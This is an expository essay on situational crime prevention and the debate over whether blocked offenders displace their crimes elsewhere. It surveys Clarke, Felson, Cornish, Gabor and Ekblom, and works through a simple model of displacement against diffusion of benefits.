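# Situational crime prevention and the displacement objection

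## What situational crime prevention is

Situational crime prevention tries to reduce crime by changing the settings in which it happens rather than the people who commit it. For example, a bank puts a screen across its counter, or a bus company has passengers drop exact fares into a safe so that the driver holds no cash. Each measure makes one particular crime less worth trying, without making anyone more honest or threatening longer sentences. The standing objection is that such measures only displace crime, because a robber who cannot rob the bus will rob something else.

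Ronald Clarke, one of the British researchers who founded the approach, gave the usual definition in *Situational Crime Prevention* (1997). Under this definition, a situational measure targets a highly specific form of crime. It changes the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible, so that a wide range of offenders see the crime as harder and riskier, or less rewarding and excusable.

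"Highly specific" means narrower than legal categories. Clarke's example is Barry Poyner and Barry Webb's study of burglary in a British city. Burglars who wanted cash or jewellery mostly went on foot to older houses near the centre. Burglars who wanted televisions and video recorders drove to newer suburbs, because they needed a car to carry the goods. They had to park near the house, but not so near that anyone noticed. For the inner city, Poyner and Webb proposed better security and surveillance at the point of entry. For the suburbs, they mostly proposed layouts that would let residents see the roads and parking places.

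### From the criminal to the crime

For much of the twentieth century, criminologists asked why some people become criminals. Edwin Sutherland, an American sociologist often described as the father of the field, wrote in 1947 that the problem was "to explain the criminality of behavior, not the behavior, as such". He thought opportunity was perhaps the least important thing a situation supplied. He later retracted this view in a paper he left unpublished. Clarke admitted in 2012 that he and his colleagues had not known of that paper when they began.

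Situational crime prevention starts from a narrower question, which is why a crime happened at a particular place and time, against a particular target. Even if we knew exactly how a man became a burglar, we still wouldn't know why he broke into one particular house on a Tuesday afternoon, or whether he would have broken into anything at all if that house had been locked. In his 1997 book, Clarke argued that criminology had mistaken explaining the criminal for explaining crime, and so had also mistaken dealing with criminals for controlling crime. Textbooks therefore discussed courts, prisons and upbringing, but left out the locks, alarms and stock checks that people and firms rely on every day. Clarke called situational prevention the "scientific arm" of those routine precautions.

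Situational crime prevention assumes that anybody has some chance of offending, depending on the circumstances, so it does not draw a hard line between criminals and everyone else. Early evidence for this came from the 1920s, when the American researchers Hartshorne and May gave some 11,000 children chances to cheat, steal and lie at home, at parties and in athletic contests. Children who were dishonest in one setting were often honest in a slightly different one, and only a very small minority behaved honestly throughout.

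### The Home Office Research Unit

The approach began in the early 1970s in the Home Office Research Unit, the criminological research department of Britain's interior ministry. The unit had spent years studying whether institutions could reform young offenders, with discouraging results, but one by-product of the work looked useful. Clarke and a colleague, Martin, had studied absconding from training schools, which were residential institutions for young offenders. They found that a boy's personality and background explained absconding less well than the school's regime and surroundings did. At one school, nearly three times as many boys ran away in November as in June, which the researchers attributed to the long dark nights. In another of the unit's studies, Ian Sinclair found that whether a boy in a probation hostel absconded or reoffended depended more on the warden than on the boy's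 history.

If design could prevent absconding from a school, it might also prevent some thefts in a town. The unit had also reviewed the alternatives (longer sentences, more preventive policing, social programmes) and saw little room for practical and ethical improvement in any of them. Still, it was a large inference from absconding to crime. Clarke later conceded that a study of misbehaviour in institutions could hardly convince anyone about crime in general, and that research on children cheating on tests was not much better as a foundation.

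In 1976 the unit published *Crime As Opportunity*, in which Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues distinguished "physical" prevention, which makes a crime more difficult to commit, from "social" prevention, which tries to make up for the deprivations that supposedly lead to crime. They asked criminologists to take physical prevention seriously and presented two studies, one on steering-column locks and car theft, the other on damage to buses. *Crime As Opportunity* was poorly received. A reviewer in the *Prison Service Journal* compared the idea to playing with one's toes and predicted that it would not catch on.

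Clarke (1980), in *Situational crime prevention*, named the approach and gave the first full statement of it. He proposed looking at the choices offenders make, an idea that he and Derek Cornish later developed into a theory of offender choice, instead of the conventional focus on disposition. In the conventional view, blocking an opportunity only suppresses an impulse, which then comes out on another occasion and perhaps in a more harmful form. That view makes sense if crime comes from a fixed disposition.

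### Five ways to change a situation

A measure can act on an offender's decision in five ways. It can increase the effort, as an entry phone does at the door of a block of flats. It can increase the risk, as a convenience store does by keeping two clerks on at night so that there is an extra witness. It can reduce the reward, as an ink tag does because a thief who forces it off a coat ruins the coat. It can remove a provocation, as football grounds do when they separate rival supporters. Finally, it can remove an excuse. With a litter bin nearby, a person can still drop a wrapper but can't think there was nowhere else to put it.

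The standard reference is a table with five techniques under each of these headings, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* sets out in full with examples. Under effort, it lists hardening targets, controlling access, screening exits, deflecting offenders and controlling tools and weapons. Clarke's version in the early 1990s had twelve techniques, all to do with effort, risk or reward. He and Ross Homel raised the number to sixteen in 1997 and added excuses, because by then people were using the approach against tax evasion, drunk driving and other offences by otherwise law-abiding people. Cornish and Clarke added provocations in the version with 25 techniques, published in 2003. Richard Wortley had noticed that crowding, discomfort and rude treatment set off violence in both prisons and pubs, and he argued that a situation can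 push people towards an offence as well as permit one. The College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?*, guidance for British police, was still using the same five groups in July 2026.

The table is best read as a checklist. Its categories overlap (a strong door makes a burglar work harder, and the extra minutes also raise his risk), and it doesn't show which technique will work against which crime. The column for excuses is harder to justify as situational, since appealing to conscience resembles the old project of improving people. Clarke and Homel responded that a sign reading "Shoplifting is stealing" is situational in a shop with a theft problem, where a customer is deciding whether to pocket something, but not on a school noticeboard, where it is aimed at pupils' general attitude to theft.

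A situational measure acts on a place or a thing before a crime happens and doesn't require knowing who the offender is. The people who apply it are mostly shopkeepers, transport managers, manufacturers and landlords. A court punishes a person after the crime, and only if somebody has reported it and the police have found the right suspect. Punishment can prevent further crime only by deterring future offenders or by locking up this one. Situational measures also deter when they raise the risk of being caught, and Clarke cited interviews in which offenders paid much closer attention to the immediate chance of capture than to the sentence that might follow. But a sentence always comes after the harm, which matters most when the harm is irreversible.

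### Displacement and its opposite

Displacement is a change in offending, caused by a preventive measure, that gets round it. In 1976 Thomas Reppetto divided it into five forms, which Hesseling used again in a review of the research in 1994. One invented case will do for all five. Suppose a housing estate fits window locks to half its houses and sends a patrol round in the evenings. A burglar who used to work there might

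- go to the next estate (place);
- come in the early afternoon (time);
- force the door and leave the window alone (method);
- pick out the houses without locks (target);
- give up burglary and take to shoplifting (offence).

Some of these would be much easier to notice than others. A burglar's move to the unlocked houses next door will probably show up in the estate's own crime figures, but a switch to shoplifting in town will not. The European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN) briefing *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) gives the example of pickpockets who take up shoplifting because police are patrolling the busy streets, and notes that the new crimes may fall outside the district or remit of the police who ran the patrols.

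Reppetto's list covers only changes in one offender's behavior. Researchers now commonly add a sixth form, offender replacement, in which one offender stops and another takes over, as when police arrest a drug dealer and a new dealer takes over the corner within the week. Replacement needs separate treatment because nothing about the first offender's habits or nerve can rule it out. Even if the imprisoned dealer has lost all interest in dealing, the customers on the corner can still attract someone else.

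In 1976, Mayhew and colleagues divided displacement by how far an offender would go to get round a measure. They called it "specific" when the offender stays within the same kind of crime, for example by learning to disable burglar alarms or by avoiding houses that have them, and "general" when he switches to a markedly different kind. They expected a fair amount of specific displacement. They doubted the general sort, because a housebreaker is unlikely to start raiding banks, which takes a team and carries far greater risks, or robbing people in the street, which means facing the victim. Their doubt also rested on their view of crime, since they rejected the idea that there is a group of people whose antisocial tendencies must come out in one crime or another.

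Displaced crime can also be better or worse than the crime it replaces. Criminologists call displacement benign when the harm is less serious or falls on people better able to bear it, and malign when the harm is more serious. When the New York subway bullet-proofed its token booths, some robbers responded by attacking the booths with petrol fires, a case of malign displacement. A fair assessment therefore has to weigh the harm done by displaced crimes as well as count them.

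A measure can also do the opposite of displacing crime, by reducing it beyond the places, times or targets the measure covers. Clarke and David Weisburd named this diffusion of benefits in 1994. Poyner studied a fleet of 80 English double-deck buses, a few of which carried cameras, and found that damage fell across the whole fleet. The schoolchildren who had done much of the damage seemed to believe that most buses had cameras, or at least could not tell which ones did. Clarke and Weisburd would call this diffusion by deterrence, since the children overestimated their risk. They also described diffusion by discouragement, where offenders decide that the reward no longer justifies the effort. On the Kirkholt estate in the north of England, for example, many houses had their coin-fed fuel meters removed. The meters had been a favourite target, and burglars could no longer count on finding one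 full of cash in any house they entered.

A facilitator is an object or service that makes a particular crime possible or easier, such as a gun, a getaway car, a stolen credit card or a telephone that hides the caller's number. Marcus Felson and Lawrence Cohen argued in 1979 that a predatory crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone capable of guarding it. Clarke proposed adding facilitators to this scheme, which makes controlling them another way to prevent crime. Saloons in the Wild West, for example, took drinkers' guns at the door without trying to stop their quarrels. Most facilitators also have legitimate uses, so restricting them usually inconveniences honest people. But when researchers in Britain traced pub injuries to broken beer glasses, they recommended toughened glass, a rare measure that takes nothing away from honest customers.

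### Cause, or only time and place

In 1976, Clarke and his colleagues avoided the question of whether opportunity causes crime or only determines when and where a crime that was coming anyway will happen. If opportunity is a cause, removing it should reduce the total amount of crime, rather than just shift crime to other times and places. Clarke put the early silence down to "a mixture of conceptual confusion and timidity", but the evidence of the time was also ambiguous. The bus study in *Crime As Opportunity* found the most damage at the front of the upper deck and in other places that the crew could not easily watch. As Clarke himself said, this strictly showed only that vandals prefer to work unobserved, and a vandal with no upper deck might have broken a bus shelter instead. The steering-lock study did not settle the question either, because both sides could cite its results from England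 and Germany.

Felson and Clarke (1998) made the bolder claim 22 years later, in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, where they called opportunity a "root cause" of crime. They argued that nobody can commit a crime without the physical means and occasion for it, whereas plenty of people from broken homes never offend and plenty from comfortable ones do. This makes opportunity, unlike any fact about a person's upbringing, a necessary condition for crime.

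Every crime needs an opportunity, but that does not answer the displacement objection. A preventive measure removes only one opportunity, or one class of them, and a critic can reply that plenty remain. Felson and Clarke also need to claim that some offenders will not bother with the remaining opportunities because they are too far away, dangerous, unprofitable or distasteful by comparison. Whether the remaining opportunities are worse, and by how much, is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a bored boy on a bus and a man who robs banks for a living.

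## The case that fewer opportunities mean less crime

Clarke, Felson and their colleagues accept that a thwarted offender will sometimes try something else, but they deny that the number of people inclined to crime fixes the amount of crime in advance. They rely on two theories, one about how offenders and targets come together in ordinary life and the other about how offenders make decisions.

### Offenders, targets and guardians

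The core of routine activity theory is Cohen and Felson's claim that a predatory crime needs an offender, a target and the absence of a guardian at the same place and time. A guardian can be anyone whose presence deters an offender, and is usually someone like a neighbour, a doorman or a colleague rather than a police officer. Many of them guard without meaning to. Felson and Clarke listed four things that affect how attractive a target is to an offender: its value, its inertia (in practice, its weight), its visibility, and how easily he can get at it. Value here means value to the thief, so a record shop loses more copies of the latest hit than of a Beethoven recording at the same price.

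Cohen and Felson took the supply of offenders as given and used the theory to explain why burglary rose in the United States between 1960 and 1970. More women had gone out to work and more people lived alone, so more homes stood empty in the daytime, and televisions had become light enough to carry. Felson and Clarke later claimed that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television sold that year. Many other things changed steadily over the same period, so a correlation like this is weak evidence by itself. But if the explanation is right, burglary rose without people becoming more dishonest, and it could also fall without any change in their honesty.

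Clarke and Weisburd explained in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* that, under routine activity theory, crime should fall if targets become scarcer or guardians more numerous, and that the theory gives no reason to expect it to reappear elsewhere. But the theory is incomplete, because a burglar who finds one house occupied can walk on to the next, and it doesn't explain how he decides whether to do so.

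### Each crime as a separate decision

Derek Cornish and Clarke added the rational choice perspective in the mid-1980s. They assumed that people commit crimes to get ordinary things, such as money, status, sex and excitement, and that they choose, however hastily, between ways of getting them. These choices are rational only in a limited sense, because an offender has little time and patchy information and attends mostly to what is in front of him. In his 1997 book, Clarke contrasted this perspective with economic models of crime such as Gary Becker's. Critics complained that those models lumped very different crimes together, mostly ignored rewards that can't be converted into cash, and portrayed offenders as careful calculators, unlike the reckless people who commit much real crime.

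Cornish and Clarke also separated the decision to become involved in a kind of crime from the decision to commit a particular one. People decide about involvement over long periods, as they start, carry on and eventually stop. They may decide to commit a particular crime in seconds, based mostly on their surroundings. Situational measures target decisions about particular crimes but can also affect involvement. When police patrols and street closures broke up the red-light district in Finsbury Park, north London, Roger Matthews found little evidence that the women working there had simply moved to other streets. Many would have spent only three or four years in prostitution anyway, and he thought the campaign had shortened that by a year or two.

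Like the burglars Poyner and Webb studied, car thieves want different things from the same offence. A joyrider wants a car with good acceleration. A thief who breaks cars up for parts may prefer an older one, and a thief who sells them whole wants a luxury model, but not one so exotic that the police notice it. Someone who only wants to get home takes whichever car is easiest to steal.

### Who will switch, and to what

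In *Understanding Crime Displacement*, Cornish and Clarke (1987) applied this way of thinking to displacement. They argued that which offenders will accept one crime as a substitute for another depends on its "choice-structuring properties", such as the skill, effort and risk involved, the reward, and how distasteful the crime seems.

A teenager who steals fast cars for the pleasure of driving them won't necessarily turn to burglary if manufacturers make those cars too hard to start. Stealing cars gave him a thrill for a few minutes' work, using a skill he already had. To replace it, he would need another crime that offered roughly the same combination at roughly the same risk. Burglary would instead leave him with goods to sell, and he would have to enter a stranger's home, possibly with the stranger in it. He doesn't have to commit a fixed number of offences, so he may prefer to stop offending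 rather than switch to another crime.

The same comparison helps predict who will switch. In Clarke's example, the American car market of the mid-1980s, thieves stripped European models with good audio equipment, took American "muscle" cars for joyriding, and mostly stole expensive cars for resale. He argued that if some muscle cars became harder to take, it would make sense to look for displacement only among other muscle cars. By the same logic, a thief who strips car radios is more likely than a joyrider to turn to burglary, because houses also contain electronics and he may already know someone who buys them. Hesseling, in *Displacement*, added that offenders are most likely to turn to targets they know, or to crimes that share the choice-structuring properties of the one that has been blocked.

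Some offenders may be unable to switch to another crime because they lack the skill. Ticket machines on the London Underground used to accept a 10p coin wrapped in silver foil as a 50p, and at the peak there were nearly 95,000 of these slugs a month. After the Underground modified the machines, fake pound coins began to appear. Officials assumed that the same people were making them, but Clarke and his colleagues concluded that the makers were probably different people, who might have made them even if the machines had not been modified. Any schoolboy could wrap a coin in foil, whereas making a pound slug meant filling copper pipe with solder and slicing it accurately. The pound slugs also turned up at different stations and never reached 3,500 a month.

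Offenders do sometimes switch crimes, and the theory should explain that too. Between 1978 and 1981, after banks had made it easier to cash cheques, there was a wave of cheque-guarantee fraud in Toronto and Quebec. The criminologist Pierre Tremblay traced it to a few small teams, most of whom already committed credit-card fraud, which paid less. They had moved to a similar crime when it became more attractive, much as Cornish and Clarke would expect.

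Distaste also limits substitution. Clarke observed that many people would take small items from an employer, but few of them would mug an old lady. The argument is harder to apply to people who live by crime. Felson and Clarke replied that even a bank robber does not need a fixed income from robbery, and that when the work becomes difficult he may settle for less money, as people in other trades do. That is plausible, but it does not show how many robbers would settle for less and how many would look for another way to get the money.

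### Near causes and far causes

None of this would reduce total crime if opportunity only determined when and where crimes took place. In 1976 Clarke and his colleagues avoided calling opportunity a cause, and in 2012 Clarke explained why. He had been impressed by Barbara Wootton, a British social scientist who argued that the search for causes never ends. A doctor explains diabetic symptoms by the sugar in the patient's blood, then explains the sugar by a failing pancreas, and so on. Clarke spent sleepless hours on whether opportunity was a necessary or a sufficient condition of crime, and ended up more confused. He also found opportunity very hard to define. For burglary alone, it might mean that most people in the country now work away from home, that one estate has coin-fed meters, or that one door has a poor lock. Critics who blamed crime on maternal deprivation or subcultures had no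 such qualms about calling those things causes.

In 1994, Paul Ekblom distinguished near causes of crime from far ones. A far cause, such as childhood neglect, acts years before the crime and through many intervening steps. A near cause, such as an unlocked door, acts at the scene, and Ekblom held that its effect was more powerful and immediate. Nick Tilley added that anyone who names a cause should be able to explain how it produces its effect, which is easier for an unlocked door than for childhood neglect. A cause that is easy to trace is not necessarily important, but an unlocked door has the practical advantage that someone can lock it right away.

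In 1998, Felson and Clarke finally claimed that opportunity was a cause of crime. They had not solved the philosophical problem, and by Clarke's account they "simply decided to assert" the claim. Gloria Laycock, who had led the Home Office's research for the police, had asked for their paper because she thought it would help persuade police and local authorities to use situational measures.

They did have better evidence by then, though some of it was weaker than Clarke suggested. He and Mayhew had calculated that, hour for hour, the risk of car theft was eleven times greater in a public car park than in the owner's driveway, and 225 times greater than in the owner's garage. Clarke took this as strong evidence that easy opportunities cause theft. But the comparison has the same gap as the early study of vandalism on buses. A thief who wants a car will go to the car park, and the figures cannot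 show what he would have done if every car had been in a garage.

By 2012 Clarke had gone further, arguing that easy opportunities could draw in people with no previous leaning towards crime, and that criminally inclined people who regularly met such opportunities would start to look for more. If so, opportunity helps to create offenders as well as allowing existing ones to commit crimes. One crime can also lead to another, as the Dutch criminologist Jan van Dijk noticed with bicycle theft. Someone whose bicycle is stolen steals another to replace it, and the next owner does the same, so a good lock on the first bicycle might prevent several thefts.

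Clarke admitted that the evidence for these bolder claims needed strengthening. To persuade doubters, he borrowed a thought experiment from Tilley and Laycock in which society gives up locks, customs checks and ticket inspections and leaves parking money in an open pot. Hardly anyone would expect crime to stay the same. But imagining the removal of every barrier at once doesn't show whether adding one more would reduce crime, which is usually the practical question.

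### Why the benefits can spread

Clarke and Weisburd attributed both kinds of diffusion to offenders' misjudgments, of risk in the case of deterrence and of effort in the case of discouragement. They used deterrence to explain two examples. After a university library put electronic tags in its books, thefts of audiovisual cassettes fell as sharply as thefts of books, although the system could not detect a stolen cassette. In parts of New Jersey, annoying phone calls fell by about 20% after Caller-ID arrived, when only 1 or 2% of customers had the device. Callers usually could not tell who had it.

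Security measures can discourage offenders beyond the places they protect, even if the risk of arrest has not changed. Birmingham improved the lighting and reduced the crowding in its most vulnerable city-centre market, and thefts fell in all the central markets. Poyner and Webb thought that the whole area had become less attractive to thieves. When London post offices fitted screens to stop robberies over the counter, there were also fewer robberies of staff and customers whom the screens did not protect. Fear of capture is a poor explanation, because screens do not make arrest more likely. Ekblom thought that robbers had formed a general impression that the post offices had improved their security.

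Felson and Clarke expected diffusion to fade as offenders discovered that they had overestimated the risk. They cited the early days of the breathalyser, when drunk driving dropped and then rose again as drivers learned how rarely the police stopped anyone. Diffusion may also depend largely on whether offenders can see which targets are protected. Clarke and Weisburd noted that owners who buy a tracking device for their car like to advertise it, which helps thieves find cars without one. If the authorities instead fitted hidden devices to a random selection of cars, thieves would have to treat every car as a risk.

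Diffusion makes evaluation harder, because if a measure also cuts crime in the comparison area, it will appear to have done nothing. In the 1970s researchers studied cameras in some London Underground stations and found that thefts and robberies also fell in nearby stations without them. They attributed the fall in the nearby stations to coincidence, but Clarke and Weisburd said it could just as easily have been diffusion. The two explanations are equally plausible, so a researcher who counts every such fall as a benefit will overrate the measure.

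### Displacement worth having

Barr and Pease gave a different reply to the displacement objection in 1990, arguing that benign displacement is worth having and that it includes a fairer spread of crime across a community. That idea influenced the design of the project on the Kirkholt estate, which gave priority for better security to homes that had recently been burgled. Suppose that burglars would otherwise break into one house five times in a year, and that new locks there spread the five burglaries over five other houses. The number of burglaries is the same, but no household is burgled repeatedly. Whether this is an improvement depends on what is fair, which crime figures don't measure, and the neighbours burgled for the first time may not consider it one.

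This reply treats harm as more important than the number of crimes. It therefore also implies, perhaps to its supporters' discomfort, that a measure can halve the number of crimes and still fail if the displacement is malign enough.

### What would count against it

The position would most clearly be wrong if offenders regularly replaced all blocked crimes with others. This nearly happened with British steering locks. After the locks became compulsory on new cars, new cars fell from 20.9% of all cars stolen in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft stayed roughly constant because thieves turned to older cars. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49* lists this among the few documented cases in which displacement cancelled most of the gains, at least in the short run. One such case is compatible with Cornish and Clarke's position, since an old car without a lock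 is a close substitute for a new one. Their position would be much harder to defend if car thieves took up burglary or robbery as readily as they took older cars. Evidence that new opportunities kept appearing without a rise in crime would also count against it.

Felson and Clarke's rule is that offenders displace their crimes when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. This can become circular, because a defender of the rule can infer from whether displacement occurred which of the two must have been greater. To test the rule, researchers have to identify the likely substitutes from the properties of the crime and then look for them, as Mayhew and colleagues did with cars and bicycles when helmet laws cut motorcycle theft in Germany.

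Even a good test can miss displacement. Pease pointed out that if some burglars turned to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing, complete displacement could be lost in the normal variation in crime rates. Critics can't demonstrate this sort of displacement either, but the possibility means that a finding of "no displacement" applies only to the places and crimes that researchers checked.

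In 1998 Felson and Clarke argued that if removing an opportunity reduces crime, nobody can deny that providing more opportunity increases it. But in an endnote to his 2012 paper, Clarke wrote that, strictly speaking, the findings of low displacement showed only that situational prevention is effective, not that opportunity is a cause of crime. (Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them.) He still thought the findings counted against the view that opportunity affects only when and where crime happens, because the measures had also reduced the amount of crime.

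## The case that blocked offenders go elsewhere

Most published statements of the displacement objection come from supporters of situational prevention, who state it in order to refute it. Barnes surveyed the debate in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement* (1995) and found almost no critic who had made the objection in print over the previous fifteen years.

People who oppose an objection are likely to state it less strongly than they could. The displacement objection also combines several beliefs about offenders. Someone might expect displacement because they think that the urge to offend has to come out somewhere, that offenders weigh the risks and rewards of their options, or that offenders eventually learn to overcome any obstacle. These beliefs lead to different predictions, so evidence against one can fail to count against the others.

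### If motives are fixed

The dispositional version holds that the offender's motive comes from his upbringing or circumstances, so a lock does not change it. In *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis* (1981), the Canadian criminologist Thomas Gabor called this a "hydraulic" model. In this model, the offender responds compulsively to biological, psychological, economic or social pressures, and preventive measures can deflect his response but not eliminate it.

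Sutherland, the most eminent supporter of the strict version of this view, at first dismissed the role of opportunity but later changed his mind. In a passage that Clarke quotes, he wrote that criminal behavior depends partly on opportunities to commit particular kinds of crime, such as embezzlement and bank burglary. He concluded that differential association, his own theory that people learn crime from those around them, was not a sufficient cause.

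Critics in 1976 complained that Mayhew and colleagues had denied "root causes" such as relative deprivation and anomie (a weakening of shared rules). On this view, a man who steals because he is poor will steal elsewhere after the bus company installs a safe, because he is still poor.

Gabor (1977), then a master's student in Ottawa, had already set out a fuller argument against "mechanical" prevention, such as locks and surveillance, in *The Phenomenon of Displacement in Police Prevention Programs*. Gabor argued that these measures take away the rewards of crime without replacing them. Many offenders have already tried and failed to get money or respect lawfully. Crime also has rewards besides money, such as acceptance by friends and a sense of identity. Better locks provide none of these, so a committed offender has good reason to look for another target.

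A blocked offender must also be able to switch crimes or travel. Gabor cited a study of 400 offenders in Washington, D.C., more than half of whom habitually committed at least two kinds of crime. He also cited a finding that just over 17% of the people arrested in the Washington area in 1965 lived outside the community where the crime took place. The arrest figure is weak support for his case, since it implies that about four in five had offended in their own community.

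Recorded crime could stay level even if no offender moved. Gabor drew on the sociologist Kai Erikson, who argued that the size of a community's police force, courts and prisons determines how much behavior it identifies as crime. If burglary falls, officers with more free time may enforce other laws more strictly. Gabor later called this "spurious displacement", because only the officials have changed what they do. If a researcher finds fewer burglaries and more arrests for drunkenness, the rise in arrests may only reflect stricter enforcement.

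If the dispositional view is right, displacement should be nearly complete and fairly quick, since the pressure on the offender has not eased. It should occur mostly among committed offenders, and much less among people who offend on a whim. There is no particular reason to expect the new crime to resemble the old one. The policy conclusion, for which Barnes cites Reppetto's 1976 article, is that programmes to correct the causes of criminality would work better than situational measures, though they would cost more and be harder to run.

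Opportunity theorists reply that displacement on this scale is rare. Hesseling looked at 55 studies and found no sign of displacement in 22. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Don't be discouraged by the displacement doomsters* adds that in the other 33, the displaced crime never equalled the crime prevented. That is slightly too strong, because the 55 included the study of British steering locks. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* gives the London figures, in which yearly thefts of new cars fell by 145 while thefts of older ones rose by 146.

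Still, if the dispositional view were right, most of the 55 studies should look like that one. Defenders of the view can fairly criticize the quality of the research. Barnes warned that successful projects are more likely to be published, and that most researchers had looked for only one or two forms of displacement. Many had also studied places with so little crime to begin with that a shift would have been hard to detect.

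Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of displacement. Bennett and Wright, who interviewed burglars, counted a burglar as displaced only if he would normally commit another offence on the same day. At the other extreme, any crime he commits later in life counts. Barnes pointed out that displacement can look impossible or inevitable depending on which definition a researcher picks. The dispositional view is much more plausible on the loose definition, but less interesting. If a burglar finds one house locked and breaks into another two years later, the lock has still spared someone a burglary in the meantime.

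National crime trends also offer some evidence against displacement. Clarke pointed to a 2012 volume in which Jan van Dijk and others argued that improved security best explains the recent fall in crime in most Western countries. If they are right, offenders blocked by better security did not simply offend elsewhere. But Clarke himself wrote "if their thesis holds", and a dispositional theorist could answer that people's motives had changed over the same years.

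The American political scientist James Q. Wilson gave a more practical reply in 1975, arguing that criminologists who insist on causes nobody can change will have nothing to offer policy. He may be right, but that doesn't make the causes less real.

### If offenders respond to prices

Economists can reach a similar conclusion without assuming that offenders are compelled to commit crime. When beef becomes more expensive, some households buy chicken. Similarly, when a measure makes one crime riskier or more laborious, an offender may turn to the nearest substitute. Cornish and Clarke also assume that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, so they can hardly dismiss this version of the objection.

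The early evidence for displacement was indirect. Hesseling describes several American studies that compared policing and crime across about 50 cities. The researchers assumed that heavy policing in one area pushes offenders into areas with fewer police. They generally found more crime, especially property crime, where there were fewer police. Displacement would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the police deterred local offenders and nobody moved.

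Gabor ran his own test in the township of Nepean, outside Ottawa. From March 1975, residents could join a scheme in which they engraved identification numbers on their valuables and put warning stickers on their doors. By the end of the study, 171 of the 1,093 occupied homes in one police zone had joined. Over eighteen months, burglars broke into none of the participating homes, and there were 34 burglaries in the others. Gabor found signs that burglars had shifted towards the homes outside the scheme. He also found some movement towards businesses and unmarked goods, but it was not statistically significant.

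The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The homes that joined already had fewer burglaries, averaging 1.65 per 1,000 homes each quarter, against 3.64 for those that never joined. At the earlier rate, 171 homes would have had fewer than two burglaries in eighteen months anyway, so there was very little burglary to displace. Even a clear shift would not have shown why burglars moved, because, as Gabor noted, compulsion and calculation can both explain displacement.

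### How much displacement cancels the gain

A simple model makes the economic version easier to assess. Suppose each offender has a preferred crime, a second choice and the option of not offending. When a measure blocks his preferred crime, he switches to his second choice if he prefers it to not offending, and otherwise he stops.

Let *D* be the share of blocked offenders who switch, *h*₁ the harm done by the original act and *h*₂ the harm done by the act that replaces it. The net gain per blocked act is then

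*h*₁ − *D* × *h*₂

Suppose a measure blocks 100 acts that would each have done one unit of harm, *D* is 0.3, and each displaced act is 1.5 times as harmful as the original. Thirty acts reappear and do 45 units of harm, which leaves a net gain of 55. If the displaced acts are about 3.3 times as harmful, the thirty do as much harm as the original hundred would have, and there is no net gain.

The measure breaks even when the displaced act is 1/*D* times as harmful as the original. If one offender in ten switches, the measure does more harm than good only if the new crime is more than ten times as harmful. If every offender switches, the new crime only has to be more harmful than the original. The dispositional version amounts to the claim that *D* is close to 1. In the London car thefts, *D* was apparently close to 1, provided that thefts of older cars would otherwise have stayed at their 1969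 level. The harms were also roughly equal, so the net gain was about zero.

In the model, each displaced act replaces one blocked act, which won't always be true. A burglar who needs a certain sum for drugs may have to shoplift several times to raise what he would have made from one house. Ekblom cites interviews in which Wright and Decker found that active burglars in St Louis often needed a certain sum to pay debts or buy their next fix. To cover such cases, we can define *D* as the number of displaced acts per blocked act, which can exceed 1. The model also leaves out diffusion of benefits, which would add to the gain, and offender replacement, which would reduce it.

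Most situational measures make a crime harder or less profitable rather than blocking it completely. *Situational measures and mechanisms* describes the effect as one at the margin: the people who stop are those for whom the crime was only just worth committing, while keener offenders carry on. This makes it hard to generalise from a small *D*, because a mild measure turns away the least determined people, who are also the least likely to look for an alternative. A stricter measure would turn away keener offenders too, and more of them would probably switch.

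On the economic version, the amount of displacement should vary widely from crime to crime, depending on how good the next-best option is. It should begin as soon as offenders notice that a crime has become harder or riskier. Casual offenders should mostly stop, and those who switch should be people who gain a lot from crime and have a close substitute available. Gabor later suggested that offenders try the same crime in another place first, then a different target or method, and turn to another kind of crime only as a last resort. Barnes thought this order of preference roughly matched the amount of disruption each change involved.

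The opportunity theorists accept nearly all of this, but reply that the next-best crime is often much worse for the offender, who may then prefer to stop. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that offenders struggle to adapt quickly, so they choose the easiest changes, which are mostly small. That makes displacement easier to predict, and planners can try to block the most likely substitutes as well. John Eck, an American criminologist, used the term "familiarity decay" for the related idea that the less an offender knows about an alternative crime, the less likely he is to take it up.

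The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the size of *D*. An economist who expects it to be 0.6 and a criminologist who expects 0.2 can hold the same theory of offending, and only evidence about the particular crime can show which of them is right.

### If offenders learn

Paul Ekblom, who worked for the Home Office, supported situational prevention and thought fears of displacement were exaggerated. In *Gearing Up Against Crime* (1997), he described displacement as "at worst only partial". But he also argued that for any preventive measure "eventual obsolescence is not a possibility but a certainty". A lock can fail because thieves learn to open it, even if none of them has moved to another target.

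In *Can We Make Crime Prevention Adaptive by Learning from Other Evolutionary Struggles?*, Ekblom (1999) argued that most criminals are not very inventive in the short run, so a new measure displaces a little crime and not much else changes. Over a longer period, the more enterprising ones find a way past the measure, designers respond, and the criminals respond to that. Ekblom compared this with arms races between armies and the evolution of predators and prey. He called it a Red Queen's game, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

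His best example is the safe. By about 1900, safe-crackers had forced manufacturers to use manganese steel, which resisted drilling and fire. After the First World War the oxyacetylene torch spread, and crackers could cut through the steel. Manufacturers then put copper between layers of steel to carry the heat away. So from the 1920s to the 1950s the crackers worked on the locks, and some bought locks legitimately and took them apart to find the weaknesses. After the Second World War, drill bits tipped with carbide or diamond made the walls vulnerable again, until manufacturers found laminates that broke most of the bits. Meanwhile, better alarms left thieves too little time to work.

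A security measure can become obsolete even if most offenders never work out how to defeat it themselves, because one skilled thief may be enough to find a method that hundreds of unskilled ones can copy. George Bliss, a nineteenth-century American bank burglar, bought new combination locks as they came on the market and studied them. He invented a small wire instrument that he hid under the dial of a safe, and when he returned a night or two later, he used the marks on the wire to work out which numbers to try. Few burglars could have invented that, but many car thieves could use the later discovery that striking a tennis ball with a hole in it against a door lock opened every door on one model with compressed-air locking.

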